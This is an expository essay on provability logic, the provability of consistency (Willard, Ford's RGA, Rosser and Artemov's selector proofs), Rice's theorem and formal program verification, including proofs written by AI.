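The derivability conditions treat "T proves" as an operator on sentences, much as other logics treat "necessarily". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* dates the study of this operator as a modal logic to the early 1970s. The standard system, GL, is named after Gödel and Löb. It has the ordinary laws of "and", "or", "not" and "if", the rule that □A follows once A is a theorem, and two axioms:

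- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A.

The second axiom is Löb's theorem stated as an implication. D3, in the form □A → □□A, follows from these axioms.

In 1976 the American mathematician Robert Solovay proved that a formula is a theorem of GL if and only if PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences and reading the box as "PA proves".

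There is also a simple test for whether a formula is a theorem of GL. A model is a finite set of points joined by arrows. No point has an arrow to itself, and if arrows lead from a to b and from b to c, then an arrow leads from a to c. □A is true at a point if A is true at every point its arrows reach. The theorems of GL are the formulas that are true at every point of every such model. For example, take a single point with no arrows, where p is false. Then □p is true because the point has no arrows, so □p → p is false and is not a theorem of GL. A program can carry out this test for any formula, since only models up to a certain size need checking. So although no program can decide which sentences PA proves, a program can decide which formulas in this language are general laws about provability.

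GL describes what PA can *prove* about its own provability. Solovay found that a second system, S, describes what is *true* about it. S consists of the theorems of GL, the reflection axioms □A → A and whatever follows from these by ordinary logic. So the true principles in this simple language that PA can't prove all follow from adding reflection to the ones it can.

GL also gives a way to find fixed points. If p occurs only inside boxes in A(p), the equation p ↔ A(p) has a solution that does not contain p, and T proves that all solutions are equivalent. An encyclopedia.com article, also called *Provability Logic*, gives the solution for Gödel's sentence. The table includes three more, and its last column applies when T is sound.

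| p is equivalent to | solution | does T prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| ¬□p (Gödel) | Con(T) | no, and T does not refute it |
| □p (Henkin) | 0 = 0 | yes |
| □¬p | ¬Con(T) | no, and T does not refute it |
| □p → φ (Löb) | □φ → φ | only if T proves φ |

All Gödel sentences built from the standard box are therefore equivalent in T to Con(T). The last row shows that the sentence L in Löb's proof is equivalent to the reflection sentence for φ.

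### Machine-checked proofs

Textbooks often leave out much of the proof of D3 because writing it in full is so tedious. Proof assistants do not allow such omissions. Natarajan Shankar completed the first machine-checked proof of the first incompleteness theorem in 1986. Russell O'Connor followed in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq, and John Harrison produced another in HOL Light. The second theorem took longer. *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems for the Theory of Hereditarily Finite Sets* (Paulson, 2014) describes what was apparently its first machine-checked proof, in Isabelle.

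Paulson replaced PA with a theory of finite sets whose members are also finite sets, and so on down to the empty set. This theory can represent a formula as a nested set, so the proof needs no prime factorisation and never uses multiplication. Even so, he needed more than 200 lines to prove elementary facts about subsets, and about 600 to show that coded substitution has only one result.

D3 follows from the more general fact that T proves A → □A whenever A is a sentence that a search could confirm. Proving this requires reasoning about all values of a variable x at once, and so about the code of a term that names x. In their detailed presentations, George Boolos and Stanisław Świerczkowski write that code as Q(x). The theory has no symbol for such a function, so they treat Q(x) as an abbreviation that leaves x free inside the formula. Paulson found that this fails when there are several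 variables, because the value of x could be the code of another variable, and a later substitution could then change it by mistake. The remedy is to introduce a new variable x′ and keep the assumption "x′ is the code of a name for x" outside the coded formula.

Paulson also found a gap in Świerczkowski's proof. A set can have several names, because one can insert its members in different orders. Świerczkowski used an ordering of all the sets to choose one name for each, but did not show in enough detail how to define that ordering inside the theory. Paulson avoided the ordering by proving the facts about membership and subsets together, for any name.

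Saitou and Noguchi formalised both theorems in Lean, working entirely within arithmetic, and finished in September 2024. They used the completeness theorem for first-order logic, which states that T proves a sentence if the sentence is true in every structure that satisfies T's axioms. This let them use ordinary mathematical reasoning about an arbitrary such structure and avoid most of the work of writing proofs in a formal system inside another formal system, itself inside Lean. They encoded finite sets as numbers by defining x to belong to y if digit x of y in binary is 1, counting from 0 on the right. For example, 5 is 101 in binary and represents {0, 2}.

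Solovay's theorem followed in April 2025. AI wrote none of the code for these three results. Saitou and Noguchi later used Claude to help prove a classification of all provability logics, and most of that work, along with a reorganisation of the code, took about three weeks. In a separate experiment, a language model produced a complete Lean proof that PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem. Saitou and Noguchi are still reading through the proof's definitions, since Lean does not check whether a definition matches the intended concept.

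The formal work helped clarify the exact assumptions of the second theorem. When a program can list T's axioms but perhaps not recognise them, Craig's trick replaces T with an equivalent theory whose axioms a program can recognise. This is enough for the first theorem but not for the second, because it only shows that T does not prove the consistency of the replacement theory. To extend the result to T's own consistency sentence, T has to prove that both theories have the same theorems, so Craig's trick must itself be carried out inside arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi have not yet done this.

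Another case is a variant of the second theorem by the American logician Robert Jeroslow, which expresses consistency as "no sentence is both provable and refutable". Grobner describes it as needing only D1 and D2, but the version in Lean does not use D2. Let J be a sentence equivalent to "T refutes J", and suppose that T proves J → □J. Then T proves that if J is true, J is both provable and refutable. If T proved this form of consistency, it would refute J. Since T can verify that refutation, it would also prove "T refutes J", which is equivalent to J, so T would be inconsistent. The assumption J → □J is an instance of the general fact behind D3, so this proof still requires the hardest part of the usual one.

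## What a theory can prove about its own consistency

Gödel's second theorem applies to theories with enough arithmetic, classical logic and a consistency sentence, Con(T), built from the standard provability predicate. If one of these changes, a theory may be able to prove something that at least resembles its own consistency. Each exception has a drawback, and a good way to find it is to ask what someone who doubted the theory could learn from the proof.

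### Weaker arithmetic

The theory T*, which has its own consistency as an axiom, is inconsistent because the second theorem applies to it. Starting in 1993, the American computer scientist Dan Willard described theories that contain such an axiom but are still consistent, because they have too little arithmetic for the theorem's proof to work. Their languages have symbols for subtraction and division instead of addition and multiplication. They can still express "x times y is z" as a relation between three numbers, and some prove that any two numbers have a sum, but none proves that multiplication is *total*, meaning that any two numbers have a product.

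Multiplication matters because it makes numbers grow much faster than addition does. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2,048, which has 12 binary digits, while ten squarings give a number with 1,025 binary digits. The usual proof of the second theorem uses codes of formulas that themselves contain codes of formulas, and these codes quickly become large. A theory that cannot prove large enough numbers exist cannot carry out the argument.

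Willard's theories that prove addition total prove their consistency only for a restricted kind of proof, the *semantic tableau*. A tableau starts with the negation of the sentence to be proved and breaks it into smaller parts until every possibility ends in a contradiction. It cannot establish a lemma first and use it later. Logicians can convert any ordinary proof into a tableau, but the tableau may be enormously longer, and these theories cannot prove that it always exists. They therefore cannot prove that there is no ordinary proof of 0 = 1.

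Self-verifying theories cannot be made much stronger. Willard showed that a theory that proves multiplication total cannot prove its own tableau consistency. The limit is even lower for ordinary proofs. Building on work by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay showed that a consistent theory with the basic facts about sums and products cannot prove its own consistency if it proves that every number has a successor.

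Willard's theories can be strong in another respect, since they can include, in translation, every theorem of PA of the form "every number passes test P". But having a consistency axiom is not evidence that a theory is consistent, since T* has one too. We know that Willard's theories are consistent because Willard proved it from outside those theories.

### A different logic

In *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (2026), the computer scientist Bryan Ford describes RGA, a system that keeps multiplication but changes the logic. A sentence in RGA is true or false only if a computation or proof search settles it, and some sentences are neither. A general statement is true when RGA's own proof search certifies it for an unspecified number, and false when RGA refutes it for a particular number.

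This allows definitions that would make a classical theory inconsistent. In Löb's paradox about the sentence B, "If this sentence is true, then so is A", the first step was to suppose B, derive A and conclude "if B, then A". In RGA one can draw that conclusion only after showing that B has a truth value. If A is false, computing B's value never ends, because the computation requires B's value first. The program `flip` also avoided a contradiction by running forever on its own text.

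RGA proves that addition and multiplication are total, and Ford proved RGA consistent in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a system outside RGA. The trade-off is that the familiar principle "either every number has this property or some number lacks it" is no longer a general law. For some properties, RGA proves every instance, but the general statement has no truth value.

In November 2026, Ford went further and added a rule that extends RGA to a stronger system, RGA⁺, and yields a single general consistency sentence. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, compares this to adding an infinitary rule to PA, which also makes the theory stronger and lets it prove Con(PA). If the comparison is right, the result depends on trusting the new rule as well as RGA, much as it would with an added reflection principle.

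### A different meaning of "provable"

We can also keep the theory and the logic but redefine provability. Grobner gives a deliberately silly example where "provable*" means "provable, and not the sentence 0 = 1". Any theory with a little arithmetic proves that 0 = 1 is not provable*. The new predicate is true of exactly the same sentences as the standard one if and only if T is consistent, which is what we wanted to find out.

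Rosser's trick gives a subtler version. A *Rosser proof* of a sentence is a proof for which no smaller number encodes a proof of the sentence's negation. T is *Rosser-consistent* if there is no Rosser proof of 0 = 1 in T. If T is consistent and contains Q, even Q proves that T is Rosser-consistent. Let k be the number of a T-proof of ¬(0 = 1). Q proves, case by case, that no number up to k encodes a T-proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 with a number larger than k is not a Rosser proof, because k encodes a proof of the negation.

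The same argument works for many inconsistent theories. Suppose we add to PA an axiom that leads to a contradiction only after a thousand lines. The proof of ¬(0 = 1) is very short, so under an ordinary numbering it comes before any proof of 0 = 1, and Q proves that this inconsistent theory is Rosser-consistent. The result excludes only a proof of 0 = 1 that comes before every proof of ¬(0 = 1).

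By Löb's argument, any provability predicate that gives T a provable consistency statement must violate one of the derivability conditions. Grobner's example violates D2. If D2 held for "provable*", T could show that no sentence φ is provable* together with φ → 0 = 1, which would amount to Con(T). The philosopher Michael Detlefsen questioned whether these conditions are essential to the idea of provability. D2, at least, is hard to give up, since it expresses only that one may combine two proofs by a single inference.

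### Consistency up to a given length

Let Con_T(m) be the sentence "no T-proof of a contradiction has m symbols or fewer". For each m, a consistent T can prove Con_T(m) with a proof that checks every string up to that length. With an alphabet of 12 symbols and m = 100, there are more than 10¹⁰⁷ strings to check. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák investigated how much shorter the proof can be.

Pudlák found that T has proofs of Con_T(m) whose length is at most a fixed power of m. These proofs use a definition of truth for formulas with at most m symbols. Such a definition exists and is fairly short, although Tarski's theorem rules out one for all formulas. T proves that short axioms are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. Every line of a short proof is therefore true, so no short proof can end in 0 = 1, which is false. Grobner notes that Pudlák's results cover PA and ZF.

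There is also a lower bound on the length of these proofs, which *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (Kolář, 2026) restates for theories with finitely many axioms. For some ε > 0, every T-proof of Con_T(m) has at least about m^ε symbols, which is a lot compared with the roughly log m symbols needed to write the sentence itself. (The paper's main thesis, that the definition of the complexity class NP is defective, is mistaken.)

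The proof uses a Gödel sentence with a length limit, δ(m), equivalent to "δ(m) has no T-proof of m symbols or fewer". If δ(m) had such a proof, T could prove that the proof exists and so refute δ(m), which would give a proof of a contradiction at most mᵏ symbols long, for some fixed k. Since T is consistent, δ(m) has no such proof. Formalising this argument in T gives a short proof of "if Con_T(mᵏ), then δ(m)". A very short proof of Con_T(mᵏ) would therefore give a proof of δ(m) within m symbols, which is impossible.

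Gödel's second theorem follows from the m^ε lower bound. If T proved Con(T), it could prove each Con_T(m) by substituting m. This would take only about log m symbols, which is less than m^ε for large m. The positive result does not show that T is consistent, because an inconsistent T also proves every Con_T(m).

### Finite parts of Peano arithmetic

PA can prove more than consistency up to a fixed proof length if we limit the axioms instead. The proof uses *partial truth predicates*. For each n there is a formula Trₙ that defines truth for all sentences of complexity up to n, where complexity is roughly the number of times a sentence alternates between "there is" and "for all".

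Consider sentences of the form ∃x∀y A(x, y), where a program can check A for any two numbers. Such a sentence is true if, for some x, the check succeeds for every y. The formula Tr₂ expresses this for all such A at once, by taking the code of A as an input. Each further alternation requires another quantifier in the definition, so the formulas get longer and none of them covers every sentence. For every sentence φ within its range, PA proves

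Trₙ(φ) ↔ φ,

where φ inside the brackets stands for its Gödel number. In particular, PA proves that 0 = 1 is not true in this sense.

In 1952 the Polish logician Andrzej Mostowski used such predicates to show that PA proves Con(F) for every finite set F of its own axioms. PA first proves that one can rewrite any F-proof of 0 = 1 so that its lines are no more complex than some fixed limit, which depends on F. It then proves, by induction on the number of lines, that every line of the rewritten proof is true according to the matching Trₙ. Since 0 = 1 is not, no such proof exists. (Grobner's sketch omits the rewriting and chooses the predicate after looking at the derivation. That is enough for one derivation at a time, but not for Con(F), which is about all of them.)

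Logicians call this property *reflexivity*. It implies that if PA is consistent, no finite set of its axioms can prove all its theorems, because that set would then prove its own consistency.

Let PAₙ be the first n axioms of PA. PA proves that Mostowski's method works for every n, so it proves "for every n, PA proves Con(PAₙ)". But it does not prove "for every n, Con(PAₙ)", which is equivalent to Con(PA) because every proof uses only finitely many axioms. Similarly, PA proves each instance of Goodstein's theorem but not the theorem itself.

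### Artemov's selector proof

The logician Sergei Artemov, of the City University of New York, argues that PA proves its own consistency, and that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem uses the wrong sentence to express consistency. His programme began with *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). Let C(n) be the sentence "n is not the number of a PA-proof of 0 = 1". Then Con(PA) is ∀x C(x). Artemov holds that Hilbert instead understood consistency as the *consistency schema*, the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, with one sentence for each possible derivation.

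One of Artemov's reasons comes from structures that satisfy PA but, like those for T′, have elements beyond the ordinary numbers. In some of them, every C(n) is true but Con(PA) is false, because an extra element counts as a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is stronger than consistency, so its unprovability does not show that consistency is unprovable.

That argument seems to prove too much, because every general sentence of arithmetic also applies to the extra elements of such structures. The sentence expressing Goldbach's conjecture does too, and nobody thinks it misstates the conjecture for that reason. For the ordinary numbers, Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent.

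A better argument concerns what mathematicians accept as a proof. *Complete induction* is the principle that if a property holds of each number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then it holds of every number. No single sentence of PA states this for all formulas. The standard textbook proof applies ordinary induction to "every number below x has the property", and this method gives a PA-proof for any given formula. Most people would say PA proves complete induction.

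Artemov's general notion is the selector proof, which already appeared with Goodstein's theorem. It consists of a program, called the *selector*, that writes out a proof of each instance, and a PA-proof that the program always succeeds. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, gives a simple example in answer to a question from the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. Let PA^ω be Turing's theory T_ω, which combines all the finite stages, with PA as the starting theory. Given a derivation in PA^ω, find a stage that contains all its axioms. The consistency of that stage is an axiom of PA^ω, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. This argument seems perfectly good, even though PA^ω does not prove Con(PA^ω), by the second theorem. Artemov answered that the argument is a selector proof.

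For PA itself, the selector takes a derivation D and does the following:

1. Join all the lines of D with "and" into one sentence S, and find an n large enough for its complexity.
2. Write out a PA-proof of S → Trₙ(S).
3. Use D itself to write out a PA-proof of S.
4. Combine these into a PA-proof that every line of D is true according to Trₙ.
5. Add a PA-proof that 0 = 1 is not true according to Trₙ.
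6. Conclude that 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

Every step is mechanical, and PA proves that the selector works for every derivation D. This differs from a proof of Con(PA) because the choice of n depends on D. Each derivation gets its own truth predicate because no single predicate works for all of them.

Artemov calls a selector proof *compact* if all the proofs that its selector produces use axioms from one finite part of PA. Gadsby observed that PA can turn any compact selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on into an ordinary proof of ∀x F(x), because PA can prove that its finite parts are reliable. In *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), Artemov therefore reads the second theorem as excluding only compact proofs of consistency. The selector proof of PA's consistency is not compact, because it needs induction for more and more complex formulas.

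### Heck's objection

Many logicians were unimpressed. In *Forward*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Chow (2019) pointed out that similar facts about finite parts of PA and ZF were well known, and doubted that Artemov had found any new philosophical insight.

The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck made a more specific objection on the same list. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Heck (2019) considered the statement "for every n, T proves that n is not a proof of 0 = 1", and showed that a theory much weaker than PA proves this for every T that contains Q. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that n is not a proof of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, and T can prove this by calculation. The argument works in either case, so it applies even to PA + 0 = 1, whose axioms are contradictory. Heck compared this notion of consistency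 with Rosser consistency, which is also too easy to prove.

Artemov (2019) replied in the same thread that this was a misunderstanding, because the 2019 paper had mentioned Heck's notion only to reject it and its actual proposal was different. Heck answered that the paper's proof was still only an informal version of a proof of the weak notion.

Artemov later illustrated the difference with a trivial selector. Given x, it checks whether x is a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out the check as a PA-proof of C(x). If so, it extends x with a derivation of C(x) from the contradiction. PA proves that this selector always succeeds, and Artemov accepts that it gives a proof of the schema. But the selector does not prove consistency, because if x did prove 0 = 1, it would supply what Artemov calls a fake proof. Artemov therefore also requires a *contentual* proof, an ordinary mathematical argument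 that a given derivation cannot end in 0 = 1. Formalising that argument in PA then confirms that it uses no assumptions from outside PA.

Grobner's definitions reflect this distinction. A *scheme-level* selector only has to produce a proof of each C(n), so the trivial one qualifies. An *informative* selector has to find the axioms that the derivation uses, take a proof that this finite set is consistent, and conclude that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. Grobner shows that ZF has an informative selector as well.

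Unlike the trivial selector, the informative one gives a reason, but it does not detect an inconsistent theory. Artemov's construction applies to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, including PA + 0 = 1. Let D be the one-line derivation "0 = 1". The theory proves this line, so it proves that the line is true according to Trₙ. It also proves that 0 = 1 is not true according to Trₙ, and the recipe derives from this that 0 = 1 is not a line of D. The result is a correct derivation of a false statement. Only the contentual argument fails, because one of the axioms is false, which we have to judge for ourselves.

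Artemov answers this kind of complaint by saying that the traditional view also depends on judgement, because someone has to decide that Con(PA), rather than Rosser consistency, expresses what we mean by consistency. That is a fair point about meaning, but it does not make the selector proof evidence for someone who doubts PA. Artemov's 2024 paper accepts that the value of such a proof depends on how much we already trust the theory.

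### How far selector proofs reach

Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, takes no side on whether the schema is the right definition of consistency and measures what selector proofs can do. Let F(x) be a property that a program can check. PA has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on if and only if PA proves

Con(PA) → ∀x F(x).

First, suppose PA proves that it proves every F(x). Con(PA) implies reflection for sentences of this kind (if PA proves one, it is true), so PA can prove that if it is consistent, every F(x) holds. Conversely, suppose PA proves that implication. For any x, if F(x) is true, PA proves it by calculation, and if F(x) is false, PA is inconsistent and therefore proves F(x) anyway. This is Heck's argument again.

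Now let F(x) be "x is not a proof of 0 = 1 in W", where W is a theory. PA has a selector proof of W's consistency exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then W is consistent". Such relative consistency results are familiar and useful, and proof theorists have used selectors to obtain them. If W is PA itself, the condition becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which any theory proves.

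The equivalence also explains why PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed independently in 2019. If it had one, PA would prove "if PA is consistent, then so is PA + Con(PA)". The stronger theory has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. PA does have selector proofs of consistency for some theories slightly stronger than itself, such as PA plus a weakened consistency statement called slow consistency.

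Using selectors to prove that other selectors succeed does not help. Gadsby shows that PA can establish with one layer of selectors anything it can establish with two.

### The claim about self-verifying AI

In his lecture slides *Two Models of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) says that the selector proof removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI and automated theorem provers. On his account, checking one finite certificate would be enough to trust infinitely many PA-derivations. The November 2026 survey repeats the claim about AI and adds that the result undercuts the Lucas–Penrose argument about human minds.

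Once a machine has produced a derivation, it is much easier to certify that it does not end in 0 = 1 by reading its last line. A general guarantee about derivations that nobody has seen would be more useful. The certificate is a PA-proof that the selector always yields a PA-proof of C(x). An independent checker can confirm that the certificate follows PA's rules, but whether to believe its conclusion still depends on whether PA's theorems are true.

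Even a proof of consistency would not show that a program acting on PA-proofs never acts on a falsehood. To show that, PA would need the reflection principle, and by Löb's theorem it cannot prove most of the principle's useful instances. Selector proofs add no theorems to PA, so they cannot supply the missing instances. Grobner states that selectors give neither the reflection principle nor Con(T), and Artemov acknowledges that PA does not prove the principle.

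PA does prove a weaker form called *explicit reflection*. For any particular number m and sentence φ, it proves "if m is the number of a PA-proof of φ, then φ". If m encodes such a proof, PA can use that proof to establish φ. Otherwise, PA can refute the "if" part by calculation. A selector proof even covers every m and φ. But explicit reflection only helps a program that already has a complete proof, and such a program does not need reflection.

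The difficulty returns when another program supplies a proof of "PA proves φ" instead of a proof of φ. Gadsby shows that selectors fail here even when φ is 0 = 1. PA has no selector proof of the series "if y is a proof that PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which has one sentence for each number y. If PA is sound, it proves every sentence in this series, because no number y encodes such a proof. But PA cannot prove, for any particular program, that it finds a proof of each sentence.

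## Program verification despite undecidability

The limits on what a theory can prove about itself rarely get in the way of checking an ordinary program. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, is a more immediate obstacle. It generalises the halting result. Even so, people have proved that a compiler and an operating system kernel are correct, and AI systems now write verified code.

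### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is *behavioural* if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input and on which inputs make it run for ever. Examples are "returns the square of its input" and "halts on every input". A property is *trivial* if every program has it or none does.

**Theorem.** No program decides a non-trivial behavioural property.

*Proof.* Let P be such a property, and let `never` be a program that runs for ever on every input. We can assume that `never` lacks P, because otherwise we can use the opposite property, which is decidable exactly when P is. Since P is non-trivial, some program `good` has it. For any program p and input x, we can write this program:

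```
mixed(z):
    run p on x and ignore the result
    return good(z)
```

If p halts on x, `mixed` behaves like `good` and has P. If p runs forever on x, `mixed` never reaches its second line, so it behaves like `never` and lacks P. A test for P would therefore decide whether p halts on x, which no program can do.

The recursion theorem gives a shorter proof. If a test for P existed, a program could apply it to its own text, then behave like `never` if the answer is yes and like `good` if the answer is no, so either answer would be wrong.

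Properties of a program's text are often decidable. A program can check whether another program has more than 100 lines or contains the word `while`. It can also check whether another program halts within 1,000 steps on input 0, by running it for that many steps. Rice's theorem does not apply to this last property, because two programs with the same behaviour can take different numbers of steps.

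Type checking replaces a question about behaviour with a question about text. Consider this program:

```
if 1 = 2:
    return 5 + "five"
return 0
```

A program that adds a number to a word only if 1 equals 2 will never attempt the addition. A typical type checker still rejects it, because it forbids such additions anywhere in the program's text. This rule is decidable and guarantees that accepted programs never attempt such an addition, but it also excludes some harmless programs.

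### What a verifier has to give up

Suppose a verifier can test any program for a non-trivial behavioural property. If it always gave a correct answer, it would decide the property, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible. So on some programs it must be wrong, give no answer or run for ever.

Most verification tools leave some programs undecided to avoid approving an incorrect one. Such a tool is *sound* if it never approves a program that lacks the property being checked, even if it fails to approve some programs that have it. A tool that approves nothing is sound, so a tool's usefulness also depends on how many correct programs it can approve among those people actually write.

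For any sound verifier, we can write a correct program that it fails to approve. Let `verify` be a tool that always finishes and is sound, meaning that it approves only programs that never crash.

```
dodge():
    if verify(the text of dodge) approves:
        crash
    else:
        stop normally
```

If `verify` approved `dodge`, then `dodge` would crash and `verify` would be unsound. So a sound `verify` does not approve `dodge`, and `dodge` never crashes. This proof assumes that `verify` is sound, and a second tool given the same assumption could approve `dodge`. Nobody writes programs like `dodge` by accident, and in practice tools fail to verify ordinary programs that are correct for complicated reasons.

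### Restricting the programs

In a *total* language every program halts, so there is no need to check whether a given program does. The language may, for example, require the number of rounds in each loop to be fixed before the loop starts. However, such a language cannot express some functions that always-halting programs in other languages compute.

Other questions remain undecidable, even for total languages. For any program p, there is a program that takes an input n, runs p for n steps, and returns 1 if p has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts and can be written even in fairly simple total languages. It returns 0 for every n if and only if p never halts, so no program can decide whether an arbitrary program in such a language returns 0 on every input.

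Limiting memory helps more. If a system has finitely many states, a *model checker* can follow every possible step from the starting state and determine whether the system can reach any given kind of state, such as an error. The difficulty is again the enormous number of possible states. Model checkers therefore use formulas to represent large sets of states at once, which works well for many circuits and communication protocols.

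### Approximating the behaviour

*Abstract interpretation*, which the French computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, keeps ordinary programs but tracks only rough information about them. One version records an interval for each variable instead of its exact value. Here is a program to analyse:

```
i = 0
while i < 10:
    i = i + 2
return 100 / (i − 11)
```

The analysis computes an interval of values that i could have each time the program reaches the loop test. The interval starts as [0, 0]. One round of the loop turns 0 into 2, so the interval grows to [0, 2], the smallest one that contains both. Further rounds give [0, 4], [0, 6], [0, 8] and [0, 10].

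The loop continues only if i is below 10, so the next round starts from [0, 9]. Adding 2 gives [2, 11], and the combined interval is [0, 11]. Another round gives [0, 11] again, so the analysis has reached a fixed point. This interval covers every value i can have at the loop test.

After the loop, i is at least 10, so the analysis concludes that i is 10 or 11. If i were 11, the last line would divide by zero, so the tool reports a possible error. This is a false alarm, because i is always even and equals 10 when the loop ends. A tool that also recorded whether i is even or odd could rule out 11 and approve the program, but it would still raise false alarms on other programs.

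If the loop ran a billion times, growing the interval step by step would take too long. Tools therefore use *widening*, which sets an upper bound to infinity if it keeps rising. The analysis then always finishes after a few rounds, but with less precise intervals.

### Supplying an invariant and a measure

Much of the difficulty of verifying a loop is finding the right facts about it. An *invariant* is a statement that is true every time the program reaches the loop test. A *termination measure* is a whole number that is never negative and gets smaller in every round, so the loop cannot go on forever. A person or an AI can supply these, so a verification tool only has to check them.

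The following program finds the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, which we call A and B:

```
a = A
b = B
while a ≠ b:
    if a > b: a = a − b
    else:     b = b − a
return a
```

From 12 and 18, the program goes to 12 and 6, then to 6 and 6, and returns 6. To prove that it works for every pair, we use the invariant "a and b are positive and have the same common divisors as A and B", with a + b as the measure.

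- **Start.** The invariant holds at first, because a = A and b = B.
- **One round.** Suppose the invariant holds and a > b. Then a − b is positive. Any number that divides a and b also divides a − b, and any number that divides a − b and b also divides a, so the common divisors stay the same. The measure falls from a + b to a. The case b > a is similar.
- **End.** The measure cannot fall for ever, so eventually a = b. The greatest common divisor of a and a is a, so the program returns the correct number.

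The invariant has to include "positive". If b could be 0, subtracting it from a would change nothing and the loop would never end.

None of these checks contains a loop, since each concerns at most one round. The claims that a − b is positive and that the measure falls involve only addition and comparison, so they belong to Presburger arithmetic, which is decidable. The claim about divisors needs a short separate proof. Tools such as Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, pass conditions like these to an automatic solver, which may run out of time on hard ones.

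Language models can be useful in program verification even if they often guess wrong, because a mistaken suggestion fails the check and someone can try again. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes how models proposed invariants, lemmas and proofs for more than thirty algorithms, including a difficult one that tests how well connected a network is. Finding invariants can still be hard. In *ConVer* (2026), a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, supplied enough invariants to verify 7 of 11 test programs, but the other four needed complex invariants that link several procedures.

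For every sound formal theory T, some program halts on every input but T cannot prove that it does. A program can list all the programs that T proves to halt on every input. Another program can take an input n, run the nth program on the list with that input, and return a different output. It always halts, but it differs from every program on the list, so T cannot prove that it always halts. For PA, a natural example is a program that computes Goodstein sequences until they reach 0. The measure used to prove that it halts is an ordinal instead of a whole number.

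### Code that carries its proof

Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one may take years. George Necula and Peter Lee relied on this in the 1990s when they developed *proof-carrying code*. Someone who wants to run programs from strangers first publishes a rule, such as "never write outside your own memory". A supplier then sends a program with a proof that it obeys the rule. The recipient's tool works out which formulas must be true for the program to obey the rule, and checks that the proof establishes them.

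The recipient has to trust the checker, but doesn't need to trust the supplier or know how the supplier found the proof. If an attacker changes the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches the program and the recipient rejects it, or the changed program still obeys the rule.

Compilers can use the same idea. Proving that a compiler translates every program correctly is a large task, but a tool can instead prove, after each run, that the translation from that run is correct. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a compiler that combines both methods. The coding agent Claude Code wrote all the code and proofs in Lean.

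### Two landmarks

CompCert (2005) is a C compiler with a proof that its translations preserve the meaning of the original programs. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), it took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq.

The second landmark is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 it became the first general-purpose kernel with a proof that its code does exactly what its specification describes. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the initial proof was 200,000 lines long for 8,500 lines of C and took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and new research,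 and that a repeat would take less than 10.

The ratio of lines of proof to lines of code is a poor way to compare these projects, because it doesn't measure how complicated the code is or how much the proof establishes about it. The blog post *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) objects to a table that lists ratios of 20 to 1 for seL4 and below 10 to 1 for some newer systems, as if verification now took that much less work. Heiser also explains that verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, which is a strong reason to keep a kernel small.

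The proof rules out whole classes of attack, such as making the kernel write outside an array. At a hacking conference in 2021, the American defence research agency DARPA invited people to try to take over a drone running seL4, and nobody succeeded. The kernel also runs in electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO. But the proof assumes that the hardware, the boot code and a small amount of assembly code work correctly, and so far it covers only systems with a single processor core. It does not rule out timing leaks, where an attacker learns a secret from how long an operation takes.

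### Verified code written by AI

For decades, most of the work in program verification was writing proofs by hand, and AI has quickly reduced that work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications, mostly for single functions, and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny code correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

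By 2026 the tests had moved on to whole projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) assembled 43 projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent had 90 minutes to write all the code for a project and prove every specification. The best agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 27 of the 43 projects. It proved 87% of the specifications, and those it missed often depended on a few shared invariants that it had not found. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so this result is probably out of date.

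Other results come from real projects:

- Paraskevopoulou, in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, describes how Claude Code proved one stage of a compiler correct without any human-written proof code. Experts had spent several months on the proof of a closely related stage, which served as a template.
- Agents wrote most of the proof about a multiprocessor design in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026). They also found that the design allowed behaviour that the processor's official model forbids, and suggested the right correction.
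- Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, reports more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing codebases, with almost no human work. The process found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.
- The business site Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar job had previously taken three specialists five months.
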